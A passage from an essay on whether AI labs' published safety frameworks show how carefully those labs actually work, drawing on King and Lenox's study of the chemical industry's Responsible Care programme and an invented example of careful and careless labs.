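This is the most serious objection to the sceptical argument, because a framework could then be good evidence even if every lab had adopted it for appearances. But the objection's strength depends on how many labs the framework changes, and outsiders cannot learn this from the framework. They need evidence about practice, which they lack. Even if practice improved overall, they still could not tell the 125 careful labs from the 60 that remain careless.

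The claim that outsiders see mostly uninformative features is truer of some labs than of others. Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted outside assessors and disclosed serious incidents, but outsiders have little beyond the documents for most other developers. King and Lenox relied on detailed reports that the law required from every large factory, so they thought a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. AI labs do not file comparable reports on how they run their safety tests.

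### What the argument does not prove

If a lab's structure reveals little about its practice, outsiders have little reason to change their estimate of that practice. Critics sometimes conclude instead that the practice is bad. In the invented example, seeing a framework slightly raises the chance that a lab is careful, to 51%. An outsider who already had good reason to put the chance at 90% should leave it at about 90%.

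Membership in Responsible Care did not indicate that a chemical company was cleaner, yet the industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years of King and Lenox's study. The uninformative label was therefore not evidence that chemical companies were doing nothing about pollution.

Copied safety frameworks would look equally alike whether labs followed them or ignored them, so their similarity is not evidence of decoupling. The Midas Project's case against xAI, for example, would have been the same if no other company had written a safety framework.
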